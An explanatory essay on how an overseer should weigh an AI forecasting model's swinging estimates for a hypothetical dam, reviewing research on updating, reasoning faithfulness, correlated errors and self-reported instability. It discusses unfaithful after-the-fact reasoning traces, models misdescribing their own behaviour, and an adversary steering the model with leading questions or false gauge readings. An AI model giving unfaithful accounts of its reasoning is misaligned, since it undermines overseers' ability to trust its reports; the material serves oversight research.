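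In the forecasting results, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had larger errors, even after He and colleagues allowed for differences between models, instructions and methods of reasoning. This is evidence against the possibility that a positive score is healthy because the models started out too timid and were right to become bolder. The study used the average squared error, which is half the Brier score from the tournament study, so someone who always says 50 per cent has an error of 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero was associated with an error slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 with an error above it. A comparison between set-ups can't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

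An entrenched model's estimate gradually moves further in the direction it first leaned, and an overseer who took steadiness as a sign of quality would prefer that model to a better one that changes course. The dam system's estimates swing instead, so entrenchment is a poor explanation for them. The models in this study, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, are well behind those of late 2026, and the study examined only how they reasoned with the information they had, not how they responded to new facts.

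### When news arrives

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, directly tested how language models respond to new facts. They built 1,613 pairs, each matching a question from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, with news that had appeared around the time forecasters were discussing the question. A model estimated the probability with and without the news, and the researchers compared its revision with that of the human forecasters over the same period.

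The best model's estimate matched the human one in direction (up, down or unchanged) in 35 per cent of cases. Picking one of the three at random would match about a third of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but react too weakly. These figures support the second conclusion better than the first.

The researchers' measurements may have made the models look worse than they were. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while the human forecast could move by a single percentage point. If the human forecast rose from 60 to 61 per cent and the model stayed at 6, the researchers counted a miss. Estimates taken from the models' token probabilities avoid the coarse scale, but they matched the direction of the human forecasts no more often. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or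 leave it unchanged. On that question, the best model agreed with the human forecasters 49 per cent of the time.

The two larger models did worse when given all the news since the question opened than when given only the latest item. One model's agreement on the simple direction question fell from 49 to 44 per cent, and the other more often predicted a rise when the human forecast had not moved.

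Lu and Zhang found a similar effect on accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B read news articles it had retrieved, its squared error rose from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than always answering 50 per cent, although it became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. Its average forecast rose from 33 to 49 per cent, although only 15 per cent of the events happened. A model like this raises its estimate when it has more to read about an event. At the dam, ten routine messages about seepage might raise its estimate of the danger more than one serious message would.

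Both studies used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 handles news. Small models are more likely to lose track of a long text, and that alone could explain why extra articles worsened their performance.

### Forecasts that improve during research

The most recent evidence comes from agents, which are programs that use a language model to search for information on their own. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared their system with agents based on much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model that Chen and colleagues tested.

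In Chai and colleagues' system, the agent follows one line of research and then writes a summary containing its current probabilities and the reasons for them, the facts it has found, a record of its searches, and what it still needs to look up. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the summary. Each summary records a considered estimate, so readers can follow how the forecast changes during the research. Chai and colleagues found that forecasts generally improved from the first summary to the last.

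Revising in light of evidence therefore tends to help, at least for an agent that searches well and keeps its notes in order. The notes may matter a good deal. On 126 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, an untrained model with 35 billion parameters had a squared error of 0.221 when it kept everything it had read in its context, and 0.193 when it used the summaries. Part of that improvement could be luck, given the small number of questions, but some of the harm that extra news did to the small models may have come from clutter rather than the news itself. Training lowered the system's error further, to 0.147, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human benchmark.

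Revisions can be unsound even when forecasts are better on average. Chai and colleagues also checked 150 traces by advanced agents on 30 questions and found several kinds of mistake, such as overstating the evidence or changing a probability without enough support. Forecasts from traces with mistakes were right about as often as forecasts from traces without them. Unsupported jumps may still be harmful, because with only 30 outcomes, luck could hide a difference in accuracy. So an overseer can't identify careless revisions from a few results and has to look at the reasons the model gave for them.

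### Does the trace show where the estimate came from?

Those reasons help only if they influenced the estimate. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could instead reach an answer in its internal calculations and then write a plausible argument for it.

The forced answers give some grounds for suspicion. On 59 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B would have given the same answer before writing any reasoning. Across all four tasks, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. Datta and colleagues describe much of this text as explanation after the decision.

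The text a model writes after settling on an answer could also be a check. Adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total stays the same, because it might have revealed an error. Datta and colleagues trained a simple program to stop Qwen3-4B once its answer seemed settled. Saving about 500 tokens per question reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent, but saving 1,000 on maths problems reduced it by about 4 per cent. So the later text was mostly redundant, but the model needed it to get some questions right.

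Bachmann and colleagues provide evidence that the reasoning a model writes out helps it reach an answer. They gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20 per cent of the trace let the weak models solve problems they had previously failed to solve, even when the two models came from different companies. The text must therefore contain information that a model can use. But in the lucky guesses that Bachmann and colleagues describe, the right answer did not follow from the reasoning before it.

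Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models with 20 to 70 billion parameters play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card in a form of poker. They asked each model what it thought the hidden fact was, and also trained a simple statistical program (a probe) to predict it from the model's internal numbers. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own statement. The exception was the comparison involving a secret word, for which they had to use a cruder probe.

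A model's stated estimate can thus leave out information that the model has. The statement may still be an accurate account of how the model chose its move, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, and it may pick up information that the model doesn't use in its choices. The internal estimates gave too much weight to the earliest and latest observations, and they drifted away from Bayes' rule over many rounds. If the dam model behaves like this, its estimate could depend on the order in which the readings arrive.

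The engineer should therefore check the trace's explanation, which may be accurate. Suppose that, according to the trace, the estimate rose to 55 per cent because the seepage water had turned cloudy. She can remove that observation from the input and run the model again several times, because a single answer might differ by chance. If the estimates drop back towards 10 per cent, the cloudy water probably did cause the rise. If they stay around 55, something else is keeping them high, and the explanation in the trace is wrong.

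## What should an overseer do with a changing alarm?

Rerunning the model without the cloudy water takes time, so the engineer may have to decide before she knows why the estimate swung. She can still work out how worried to be. The two unknowns in her calculation are whether the system is sound and whether the dam will fail.

### A calculation with two unknowns

Suppose the dam is old, its reservoir is at a record level, and 1 per cent of dams in this condition fail within a day, rather than the one in 10,000 assumed at the start. The engineer was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the system was sound, meaning coherent and well calibrated. A sound system that starts at 5 per cent produces swings like these on 3 per cent of nights, the most that probability theory allows. An unstable system produces them on half of all nights, whatever the dam's condition, and its figures carry no information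 about the dam.

Here is what happens on 100,000 nights when the first report is 5 per cent and any series with such swings ends at 20:

| System | Nights | Nights with swings | Failures on those nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 90,000 | 2,700 | 540 (20%) |
| unstable | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 (1%) |
| total | 100,000 | 7,700 | 590 |

The system is sound on 2,700 of the 7,700 nights with swings, so the engineer's confidence in it drops from 90 to about 35 per cent. The dam fails on 590 of them, or 7.7 per cent. That is well below the latest report of 20 per cent but nearly eight times the base rate. The same sum as a formula is

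chance of failure = s × e + (1 − s) × b

where s is the chance that the system is sound, e its latest estimate and b the base rate.

Philosophers use similar calculations to study testimony, where a surprising claim changes a listener's opinion of both the claim and the speaker. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several Bayesian models that differ subtly in their assumptions and therefore in their results. For the dam, the assumption to check is the one about how an unsound reporter behaves.

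### Why the answer falls back to the base rate

If the engineer became certain that the system was broken, s would be zero and the chance of failure would be 1 per cent, the same as her estimate without the system, because a broken system's alarm gives no evidence either way about the dam. The alarm would be evidence of safety only if it sounded more often on safe nights than before failures.

The base rate has to reflect everything else the overseer knows. If an inspector found new cracks yesterday, she should fall back on the failure rate of cracked dams with full reservoirs. An unstable system may not be entirely useless. If dams fail on 5 per cent of the nights when an unstable system produces a series like this one, her estimate should be 10 per cent instead of 8.

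A real hazard can also make an unstable system's estimate swing more, because damaged gauges give contradictory readings. Suppose an unstable system swings on 90 per cent of nights before a failure and on 30 per cent of safe nights. When such a system swings, the chance of failure is then about 3 per cent rather than 1, which alone would raise the overall chance of failure from about 8 to about 9 per cent. The full calculation gives 11 per cent because unstable systems are now assumed to swing less often on safe nights, which are nearly all nights. The swings are therefore weaker evidence that the system is unstable, and the chance that it is sound is 47 per cent.

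### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one assumption of the original calculation at a time.

| Assumption changed | System is sound | Dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35% | 7.7% |
| engineer was 99% sure of the system | 86% | 17% |
| engineer was 50% sure of the system | 6% | 2.1% |
| sound systems swing on 9% of nights | 62% | 13% |
| sound systems swing on 1% of nights | 15% | 3.9% |
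| unstable systems swing on a quarter of nights | 52% | 11% |
| unstable systems swing every night | 21% | 5.0% |
| base rate is 5% | 35% | 10% |
| base rate is one in 10,000 | 35% | 7.0% |

The engineer's earlier confidence in the system matters most, followed by how often a sound system's estimates swing. The base rate matters little, because 7.0 of the 7.7 points come from the possibility that the system is right. The base rate would matter much more if she had nearly ruled that possibility out. The last row also doesn't account for the effect of the first report. If failures were that rare, a sound system would seldom report even 5 per cent, so the first report should already have lowered her confidence in the system.

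### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the dam fails, and averts a loss of L if it does. With a probability of failure p, it averts p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C ÷ L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a weather precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The user should take the precaution when the probability of that loss is above 10 per cent.

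The engineer must decide separately whether to evacuate a campsite just below the dam and a hospital further downstream. Sending the campers up the hill in the dark would do 1.5 per cent of the harm it would avert if the dam failed, so the threshold for moving them is a 1.5 per cent probability of failure. Moving the patients at night would kill one of them on average and would save ten if the dam failed, so the threshold for the hospital is 10 per cent. At 7.7 per cent, she should move the campers but not yet the patients.

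Rearranging the first formula gives the lowest chance of soundness that justifies acting, where t is the threshold:

s > (t − b) ÷ (e − b)

For the campsite, the engineer needs to be only 0.5/19, or about 3 per cent, sure that the system is sound, so she should wake the campers even if she is 95 per cent sure that it is broken. For the hospital she needs to be 9/19, or 47 per cent, sure, and she is only 35 per cent sure, so she should not act there. Her trust in the system matters only for precautions whose threshold lies between the base rate of 1 per cent and the latest estimate of 20 per cent. If the threshold were lower, she would act without any report, and if it were higher, she would not act even if she trusted the report completely.

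Overseers have reason to keep the diagnosis separate from the decision, as Pizza and colleagues do for computer components. Hart and Goldwater similarly recommended that the officers who judge whether the country is under attack should not also be responsible for responding.

The simple threshold minimises the average loss over many nights, which may be the wrong aim when one loss would be catastrophic. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs one day in 30, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the system gives false alarms on about 8 per cent of safe days. Someone who wants to avoid a very bad month should accept false alarms on 23 per cent of safe days. With the accuracy Stephenson assumes, this raises the share of real events caught from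 slightly under half to three-quarters.

But false alarms can also make people less willing to respond next time, which raises the threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, account for this effect by letting compliance depend on the warning threshold. If each needless move of the hospital made its staff slower to respond in future, causing one more death on average, the threshold would rise from 1/10 to 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

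The losses are hard to estimate, and *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) acknowledges this difficulty for the whole approach. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (FIU News) reports that hurricane researchers have recently widened their estimates to include injuries and the long-term consequences of forecast errors. The engineer's figures for the hospital are also guesses, and 7.7 per cent is close enough to 10 that a modest error in those figures could change the decision.

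### Steps that can be undone

Before deciding whether to move the patients, the engineer can have ambulances drive to the hospital and staff prepare the patients for the journey, then call off the preparations if the danger passes. A reversible step takes up time and staff only until the next useful piece of information arrives, so even a low estimated risk can justify it. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in June 1980 for this reason.

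The missile-warning system had several such stages. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held the lowest, the missile display conference, 3,703 times for routine reasons and 147 times to evaluate a possible threat. Hart and Goldwater list only four conferences at the next stage, the threat assessment conference, in 1979 and 1980. The causes were a decaying rocket body, training data loaded by mistake, a Soviet exercise and the faulty circuit. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which brings in the president.

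Aid agencies respond to storm and flood forecasts in stages. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposes agreeing in advance which action each forecast probability should trigger, with the money and authority to act already in place. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network, when Cyclone Amphan formed in May 2020, the Bangladesh Red Crescent put its district staff on standby on 15 May and activated its full plan three days later. An uncertain early forecast may not justify an expensive action by itself, but *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* shows, in an idealised case, that it can become valuable when a better forecast will arrive in time for a second step.

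### Is it worth waiting?

The threshold C ÷ L assumes the engineer must decide now. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) object that this assumption neglects the value of waiting for a better forecast. They treat the decision as a sequence in which officials plan for future forecasts.

Suppose an inspector can look at the seepage water within ten minutes, and the system has not yet taken its appearance into account. The water is cloudy on 80 per cent of nights before a failure and on 6 per cent of safe nights. Of 1,000 nights like this one, the dam fails on 77. The water is cloudy on 62 of those and on 55 safe nights. Cloudy water therefore raises the chance of failure to 53 per cent, and clear water lowers it to 1.7. For the hospital, the choices compare as follows:

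| Choice | Expected deaths in 1,000 such nights |
|---|---|
| move the patients at once | 1,000 |
| never move them | 770 |
| inspect, and move them if the water is cloudy | about 270 |
| the same, if the delay costs a fifth of the lives the move would save | about 390 |

Inspecting first is the best choice by a wide margin, unless the delay loses about four-fifths of the lives that the move would save. For the campers, though, even clear water would leave the danger at 1.7 per cent, above their threshold of 1.5. Neither result would change the decision, so waiting for the inspector would only expose them for longer.

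With ambulances at the door, the hospital can more safely delay its decision because it can move patients quickly. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, measured a similar benefit in forecasts from the National Hurricane Center. In some regions where officials must decide on an evacuation two or three days ahead, each six hours they cut from that lead time may lower the false-alarm rate by more than 10 per cent.

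### An order of checks

The inspector needs ten minutes, so the engineer should call him at once and do the quicker checks while he walks to the dam.

She should first check whether all five estimates are of the same thing. This takes seconds and may remove the problem. If the 10 was the chance of a jammed gate and the other figures were for a breach, she should drop the 10 and look only at the breach estimates.

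Next she should spend a few minutes comparing the time of each revision with the log of incoming evidence, which can settle what to do about both the hospital and the campers. If serious and reassuring news arrived in turn before the swings, a sound system would have swung too, perhaps as often as an unstable one. The swings would then not be evidence against the system, so her confidence in it would return to 90 per cent. The chance of failure would be 18 per cent, enough to move the hospital. If no news arrived and the system did no further reasoning that could account for the changes, a sound system might swing like this one night in 1,000. The chance that it is sound would drop below 2 per cent and the chance of failure to 1.3 per cent, low enough for the campers to go back to bed.

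The inspector's report comes next in importance, because it concerns the dam itself. It can also restore trust in the system. For example, a simpler alarm answers only yes or no. It has a 90 per cent chance of being always right and a 10 per cent chance of answering at random, and the danger has a base rate of 1 per cent. After one yes, the chance that the alarm is reliable falls to 15 per cent, because a random answer is a more likely explanation than a rare danger. The probability of danger is now 16 per cent. If a separate source with the same reliability also answers yes, the chance that the first alarm is reliable rises back to 74 per cent, and the probability of danger rises to 78 per cent.

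The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann proposed a model that predicts this fall and recovery in trust. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested it on people and found support for it. Participants at first trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely. Overseers who respond this way to an alarming first report are not unreasonable, as long as they let later confirmation restore their trust.

While she waits, the engineer can ask the model the same question ten or twenty times with the same readings. If the answers range from 5 to 55, chance alone could have produced the swings in the earlier estimates. If they all fall near 20, something other than chance moved those estimates, and she should return to the log.

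She can also watch whether the swings are dying down. Suppose a sound system's next report is steady nine times in ten, and an unstable system's is steady half the time. Each steady report multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 1.8. If the estimate stays close to 20 per cent for three more reports, the chance that the system is sound rises from 35 to 76 per cent. The chance of failure rises from 8 to 15 per cent, because the estimate is now more believable. This check comes last because it takes time and because a frozen program also gives steady reports, so she should make sure that the readings going into the system are still changing.

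Deadbands and delays can quieten the alarm during all this, but they cannot tell her which of these explanations is correct.

### Why asking again is not confirmation

Twenty answers near 20 per cent may feel like twenty witnesses, but like repeated readings of one gauge, they share any lasting error.

Models often repeat their mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed models' answers to questions asked 50 times each. On hard science questions, when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. The students who supplied the data had not recorded the exact model version, but a smaller repeat with a known version also found high agreement and poor accuracy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that stronger models made few errors on the American law school admission test, but usually repeated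 them in all five attempts. Taking GPT-5's majority answer corrected the result on only 18 of 1,037 questions.

When a model is wrong, reasoning can make it more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with their written reasoning switched on and off and everything else about them unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51 per cent of the time with reasoning and 38 per cent without. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, but when a reasoning model is wrong, checking whether its answers agree is less likely to reveal the error.

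Asking a different model is a limited check because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not be more independent.

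Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that level, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answer 50 per cent to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors are identical whatever happens. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects shared uncertainty rather than shared mistakes.

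Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of each model's accuracy from that of shared errors. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, they would both accept 4 per cent if their errors were independent, 9.8 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.36, and about 8.2 per cent at a correlation of 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found a drop in correlation of this size when they paired models from different families instead of the same one, using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers. Joint errors hardly changed, going from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of classifier and from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent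 with another. An engineer choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to check a model without knowing the right answer, by asking it the opposite question. The chance that the dam will fail tonight and the chance that it will hold should add up to 100 per cent, so a model that gives 40 per cent for both has made a mistake. In their tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses cases where a model accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite, because those answers are consistent.

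### If nobody knows the probabilities

The 7.7 per cent is falsely precise, and an overseer might object that it is no better than a guess because the 90 per cent, the 3 per cent and the half behind it are invented. But the engineer doesn't need a precise answer to decide about the campers, because every row of the table of assumptions puts the danger above 1.5 per cent. She needs to know only whether the system has at least a 3 per cent chance of being right. Someone who leaves the campers asleep is also relying on a probability, and stating it makes it easier to challenge. For the hospital, the rows lead to different decisions, with estimates from 2.1 to 17 per cent, which is a good reason to check before moving anyone.

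She can also test her inputs against the system's past behaviour. Together, the inputs imply that the estimate will swing on 7.7 per cent of the nights when it starts at 5 per cent. If the log contains 300 nights with that starting estimate, there should have been swings on about 23 of them. If there were none, at least one of her inputs is wrong.

A stricter answer is to accept only what holds however reliable the sources are. Liberatore (2022) develops this rule for combining contradictory statements in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, arguing that not knowing how reliable sources are doesn't justify treating them as equally reliable. Applied to the dam, the rule would have to allow for a system that is certainly broken, so it would support only a danger of at least 1 per cent, and the campers would stay where they are. That seems too cautious when a needless walk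 up the hill does so little harm.

### If someone wants the warning to look erratic

If the town always ignores a warning that reverses twice within ten minutes, anyone who wants to suppress a true warning only has to make it reverse that often. The dam's owner, who would have to pay for an evacuation, could do this by sending the model a series of leading questions, and an intruder could do it by feeding false readings into one gauge. Hart and Goldwater's worry about a real attack that follows stray data applies here, except that someone has sent the stray data on purpose.

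An engineer who knows that saboteurs disrupt warnings should take swings more seriously. Among the 100,000 nights in the first table, about 4,000 end in failure without any swings, nearly all with a sound system. If someone disrupts the warnings on one in ten of those nights, the chance of failure after swings rises from 7.7 to about 12 per cent, which is high enough to justify moving the hospital. But a patient saboteur would also disrupt the warnings on one in ten of the quiet nights when the dam is safe. The chance of failure after swings would then drop to about 6 per cent, and the staff would get used to swings. A rule that always treated swings as a sign of danger would be just as easy to exploit, because anyone could force the hospital to evacuate by shaking a gauge.

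An overseer would do better to order an inspection after every unexplained swing and never to drop a precaution because of one. The campers stay on the hill until someone has evidence about the dam itself, such as clear seepage water and normal readings from a separate gauge. A saboteur who makes the estimate swing would then draw an inspector to the place he wants nobody to look. False swings could still waste the inspector's time, but that is far less harmful than a missed failure.

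The engineer also needs a record of what went into the system, including who asked it questions. She can then run the saved readings through a fresh copy of the model, without the conversation, and see whether the swings disappear. NORAD had a similar problem in June 1980, when its staff could not see what their own equipment was sending to other command posts. It later installed a display of the outgoing messages and an alarm that sounds in its own command post whenever one of those messages indicates attacking missiles.

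## How could models be trained to report their own instability?

The engineer would lose less time if the system sent much of this information along with its estimate. An instability report is a model's own statement of how much its estimate varies and why. It should name the exact event, give the current estimate and the range of recent ones, and explain each large revision. It should also say how widely the answers spread when the model gets the same question again, and what observation would settle the matter. For the dam, it might look like this:

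| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Event | the dam breaches within 24 hours if nobody lowers the water |
| Current estimate | 20 per cent |
| Range over the past ten minutes | 5 to 55 per cent, in five estimates |
| Rise from 5 to 40 | gauge 7 jumped by 30 kilopascals |
| Fall from 40 to 10 | a contractor reported testing pumps beside gauge 7 |
| Rise from 10 to 55 | no new evidence; more weight on an old note about cracks |
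| Fall from 55 to 20 | no new evidence; cause unknown |
| Spread | ten fresh answers ran from 5 to 55 per cent, with a median of 22 |
| What would settle it | the seepage water: about 77 per cent if cloudy, about 5 if clear |

The engineer can see that the contractor's message largely explains the jump in the gauge. Nothing new arrived before the last two revisions, and fresh answers vary as much as the estimate did. Those two revised estimates, 55 and 20, may therefore be due to chance, and she should send someone to look at the water.

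She can check the last line with arithmetic. If the model assigns cloudy water a probability of about 21 per cent, the average of the two results is 0.21 × 77 + 0.79 × 5, or about 20, which matches the current estimate. If the two results had been 77 and 30, no weighting could have given an average of 20, and the report would have been inconsistent.

A simple program could fill in several lines without relying on the model's account, by logging the estimates and incoming messages and asking the model the same question ten times. This is safer because a faulty reporter may also misreport its own condition, as the sensor unit on Qantas flight 72 did. The model still has to supply the causes and the observation that would settle the matter. It would also have to predict how much its answers would vary when resampling takes too long, such as when each answer requires an hour of research.

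An overseer also needs to know how much repeated forecasts normally vary. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes an agent that lists the factors behind each forecast and how much each one multiplies the odds. In that format, the contractor's message divided the odds of failure by six. When the agent was run five times on the same questions using GPT-5.4, its forecasts had an average standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The ten dam answers behind the invented report have a standard deviation of about 17 points.

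A model's average spread can hide large swings on individual questions. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), several models forecast six times whether cancer trials would finish. The median standard deviation was about 2 points for every model, including one from DeepSeek, but that model's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100 on 21 per cent of the trials. An instability report should therefore give the spread for the specific question being forecast.

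### Do models know how much they vary?

A model's internal state contains some information about whether it will succeed. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 maths problems, half easy and half hard, and trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether its final answer would be right. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.84.

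Much of this probably comes from recognising hard problems. The model solved 85 per cent of the easy problems and 32 per cent of the hard ones, so a probe based only on this grouping would have scored about 0.77. But the probe also scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it was detecting more than this grouping. David limited the model to 512 tokens, so some of the failures may have been unfinished answers.

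Knowing that an answer is likely to be wrong is different from knowing how much it would vary, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested the second kind of knowledge. They drew 50 answers to each question and asked the model to summarise, in a single attempt, everything it might have answered. They then hid a word in a further answer and had another model guess it, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. A faithful summary should lead to the same guesses as the answers themselves. Their score, SelfReflect, measures how far apart the guesses are, so lower is better. The table multiplies it by 1,000:

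| Model | Plain answer, no summary | Summary in one attempt | Summary after written reasoning | Summary of ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

All three models described the spread of their own answers worse than a plain answer did, even though a plain answer mentions no alternatives. A plain answer is the ideal summary when a model always answers the same way, but in such cases the models often expressed doubt anyway. On 36 per cent of the questions, Qwen's reasoned summary offered several possibilities although its sampled answers contained only one. Models specially trained to reason did no better.

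The models could describe how their answers varied once they had seen them. Each model in the table wrote a summary that was better than the plain answer when it was given ten of its own answers. This took roughly twice as long as writing a summary in one attempt. For now, the most dependable way to fill in the spread line is to draw the samples first.

Words of doubt in a reasoning trace are a poor substitute for training a model to report its own instability. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that one family of models wrote "perhaps" much more often when less certain, but models trained on different data showed no marked increase. An engineer would have to learn what such words mean for each model separately.

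### Does a model know itself better than others do?

The models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, but newer models may be no better at describing their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did.

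Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models' predictions about themselves seemed to describe how AI assistants usually behave. Working from a general description, the models also put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. The leading models were not detectably better than the small ones. A dam model's report that its own estimate is steady may therefore only repeat what assistants generally say.

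Other research is more encouraging. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's calculations and asked the model about its internal state. They concluded that models can sometimes answer such questions accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found evidence that this ability comes largely from the later stages of training, so further training might strengthen it. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were not consistently better than other models at predicting whether their own answers were right.

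Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the disagreement arises because the calculation that produces a single answer contains information about that answer, but no single calculation contains the model's rate of some behaviour across many situations. The spread of the dam estimate falls between these cases. It concerns one question, but each answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model has not yet written.

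*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a test close to what the dam needs. The test gives a model an ethical dilemma and asks it to predict, before any reasoning, the probabilities it will give afterwards. If the model were coherent, its average prediction would equal its present estimate.

### Scoring a predicted range

A developer could train a model to predict its own spread in four steps:

1. Give the model a question and have it state a range that should contain 80 per cent of its answers.
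2. Put the same question to fresh copies of the model and collect their estimates.
3. Score the range against those estimates.
4. Adjust the model so that better-scoring ranges become more likely, then repeat with other questions.

The scoring rule has to make honesty the best policy. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives the formal condition for a proper scoring rule:

S(P, Q) ≤ S(Q, Q)

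S(P, Q) is the average score for predicting P when the results follow Q, and higher is better. Under a proper scoring rule, no prediction scores higher on average than the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if every other prediction scores lower.

For ranges, statisticians often use the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80 per cent range, it is

width of the range + 10 × distance by which the answer falls outside it

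The penalty of 10 per point makes an 80 per cent range the best choice. Raising the top of the range by one point adds 1 to the width and cuts the penalty by 10 for every answer that still lies above it. This is worthwhile while more than one answer in ten lies above the top. The same applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a tenth of the answers above it and a tenth below.

Suppose the ten fresh answers about the dam are 5, 10, 12, 15, 20, 24, 30, 40, 50 and 55 per cent:

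| Stated range | Width | Average penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 22 | 4 | 119 | 123 |
| 10 to 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The narrow range, which implies that the model's answers are steady, gets the worst score. The range that covers everything also does badly, so a model can't get a good score by always reporting a very wide range. No range scores better than 50 on these answers. If all ten answers had been between 18 and 22, the narrow range would have scored 4 and the range from 10 to 50 would have scored 40.

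### Training on the model's own samples

The closest experiments use confidence in an answer instead of a range of probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 98 per cent of trivia questions and got 57 per cent of them right. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, ranging from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten. He then trained the model to state that confidence in a single attempt.

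The first version failed. As planned in advance, Cacioli trained the model only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so that it would not learn wrong answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model learned to state 95 per cent confidence on every question. The AUC of its stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned to do, and the AUC rose to 0.77. When the model gave 95 per cent, it was right 77 per cent of the time, and when it gave 5 per cent, it was right 22 per cent of the time. It almost never gave a figure in between, probably because its answers to 85 per cent of the training questions had been either all correct or all wrong. A control model trained on shuffled targets learned nothing useful.

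Training the dam model only on nights when its answers were stable would probably repeat the first failure. The training set also needs nights when its answers varied, including some when they varied only moderately.

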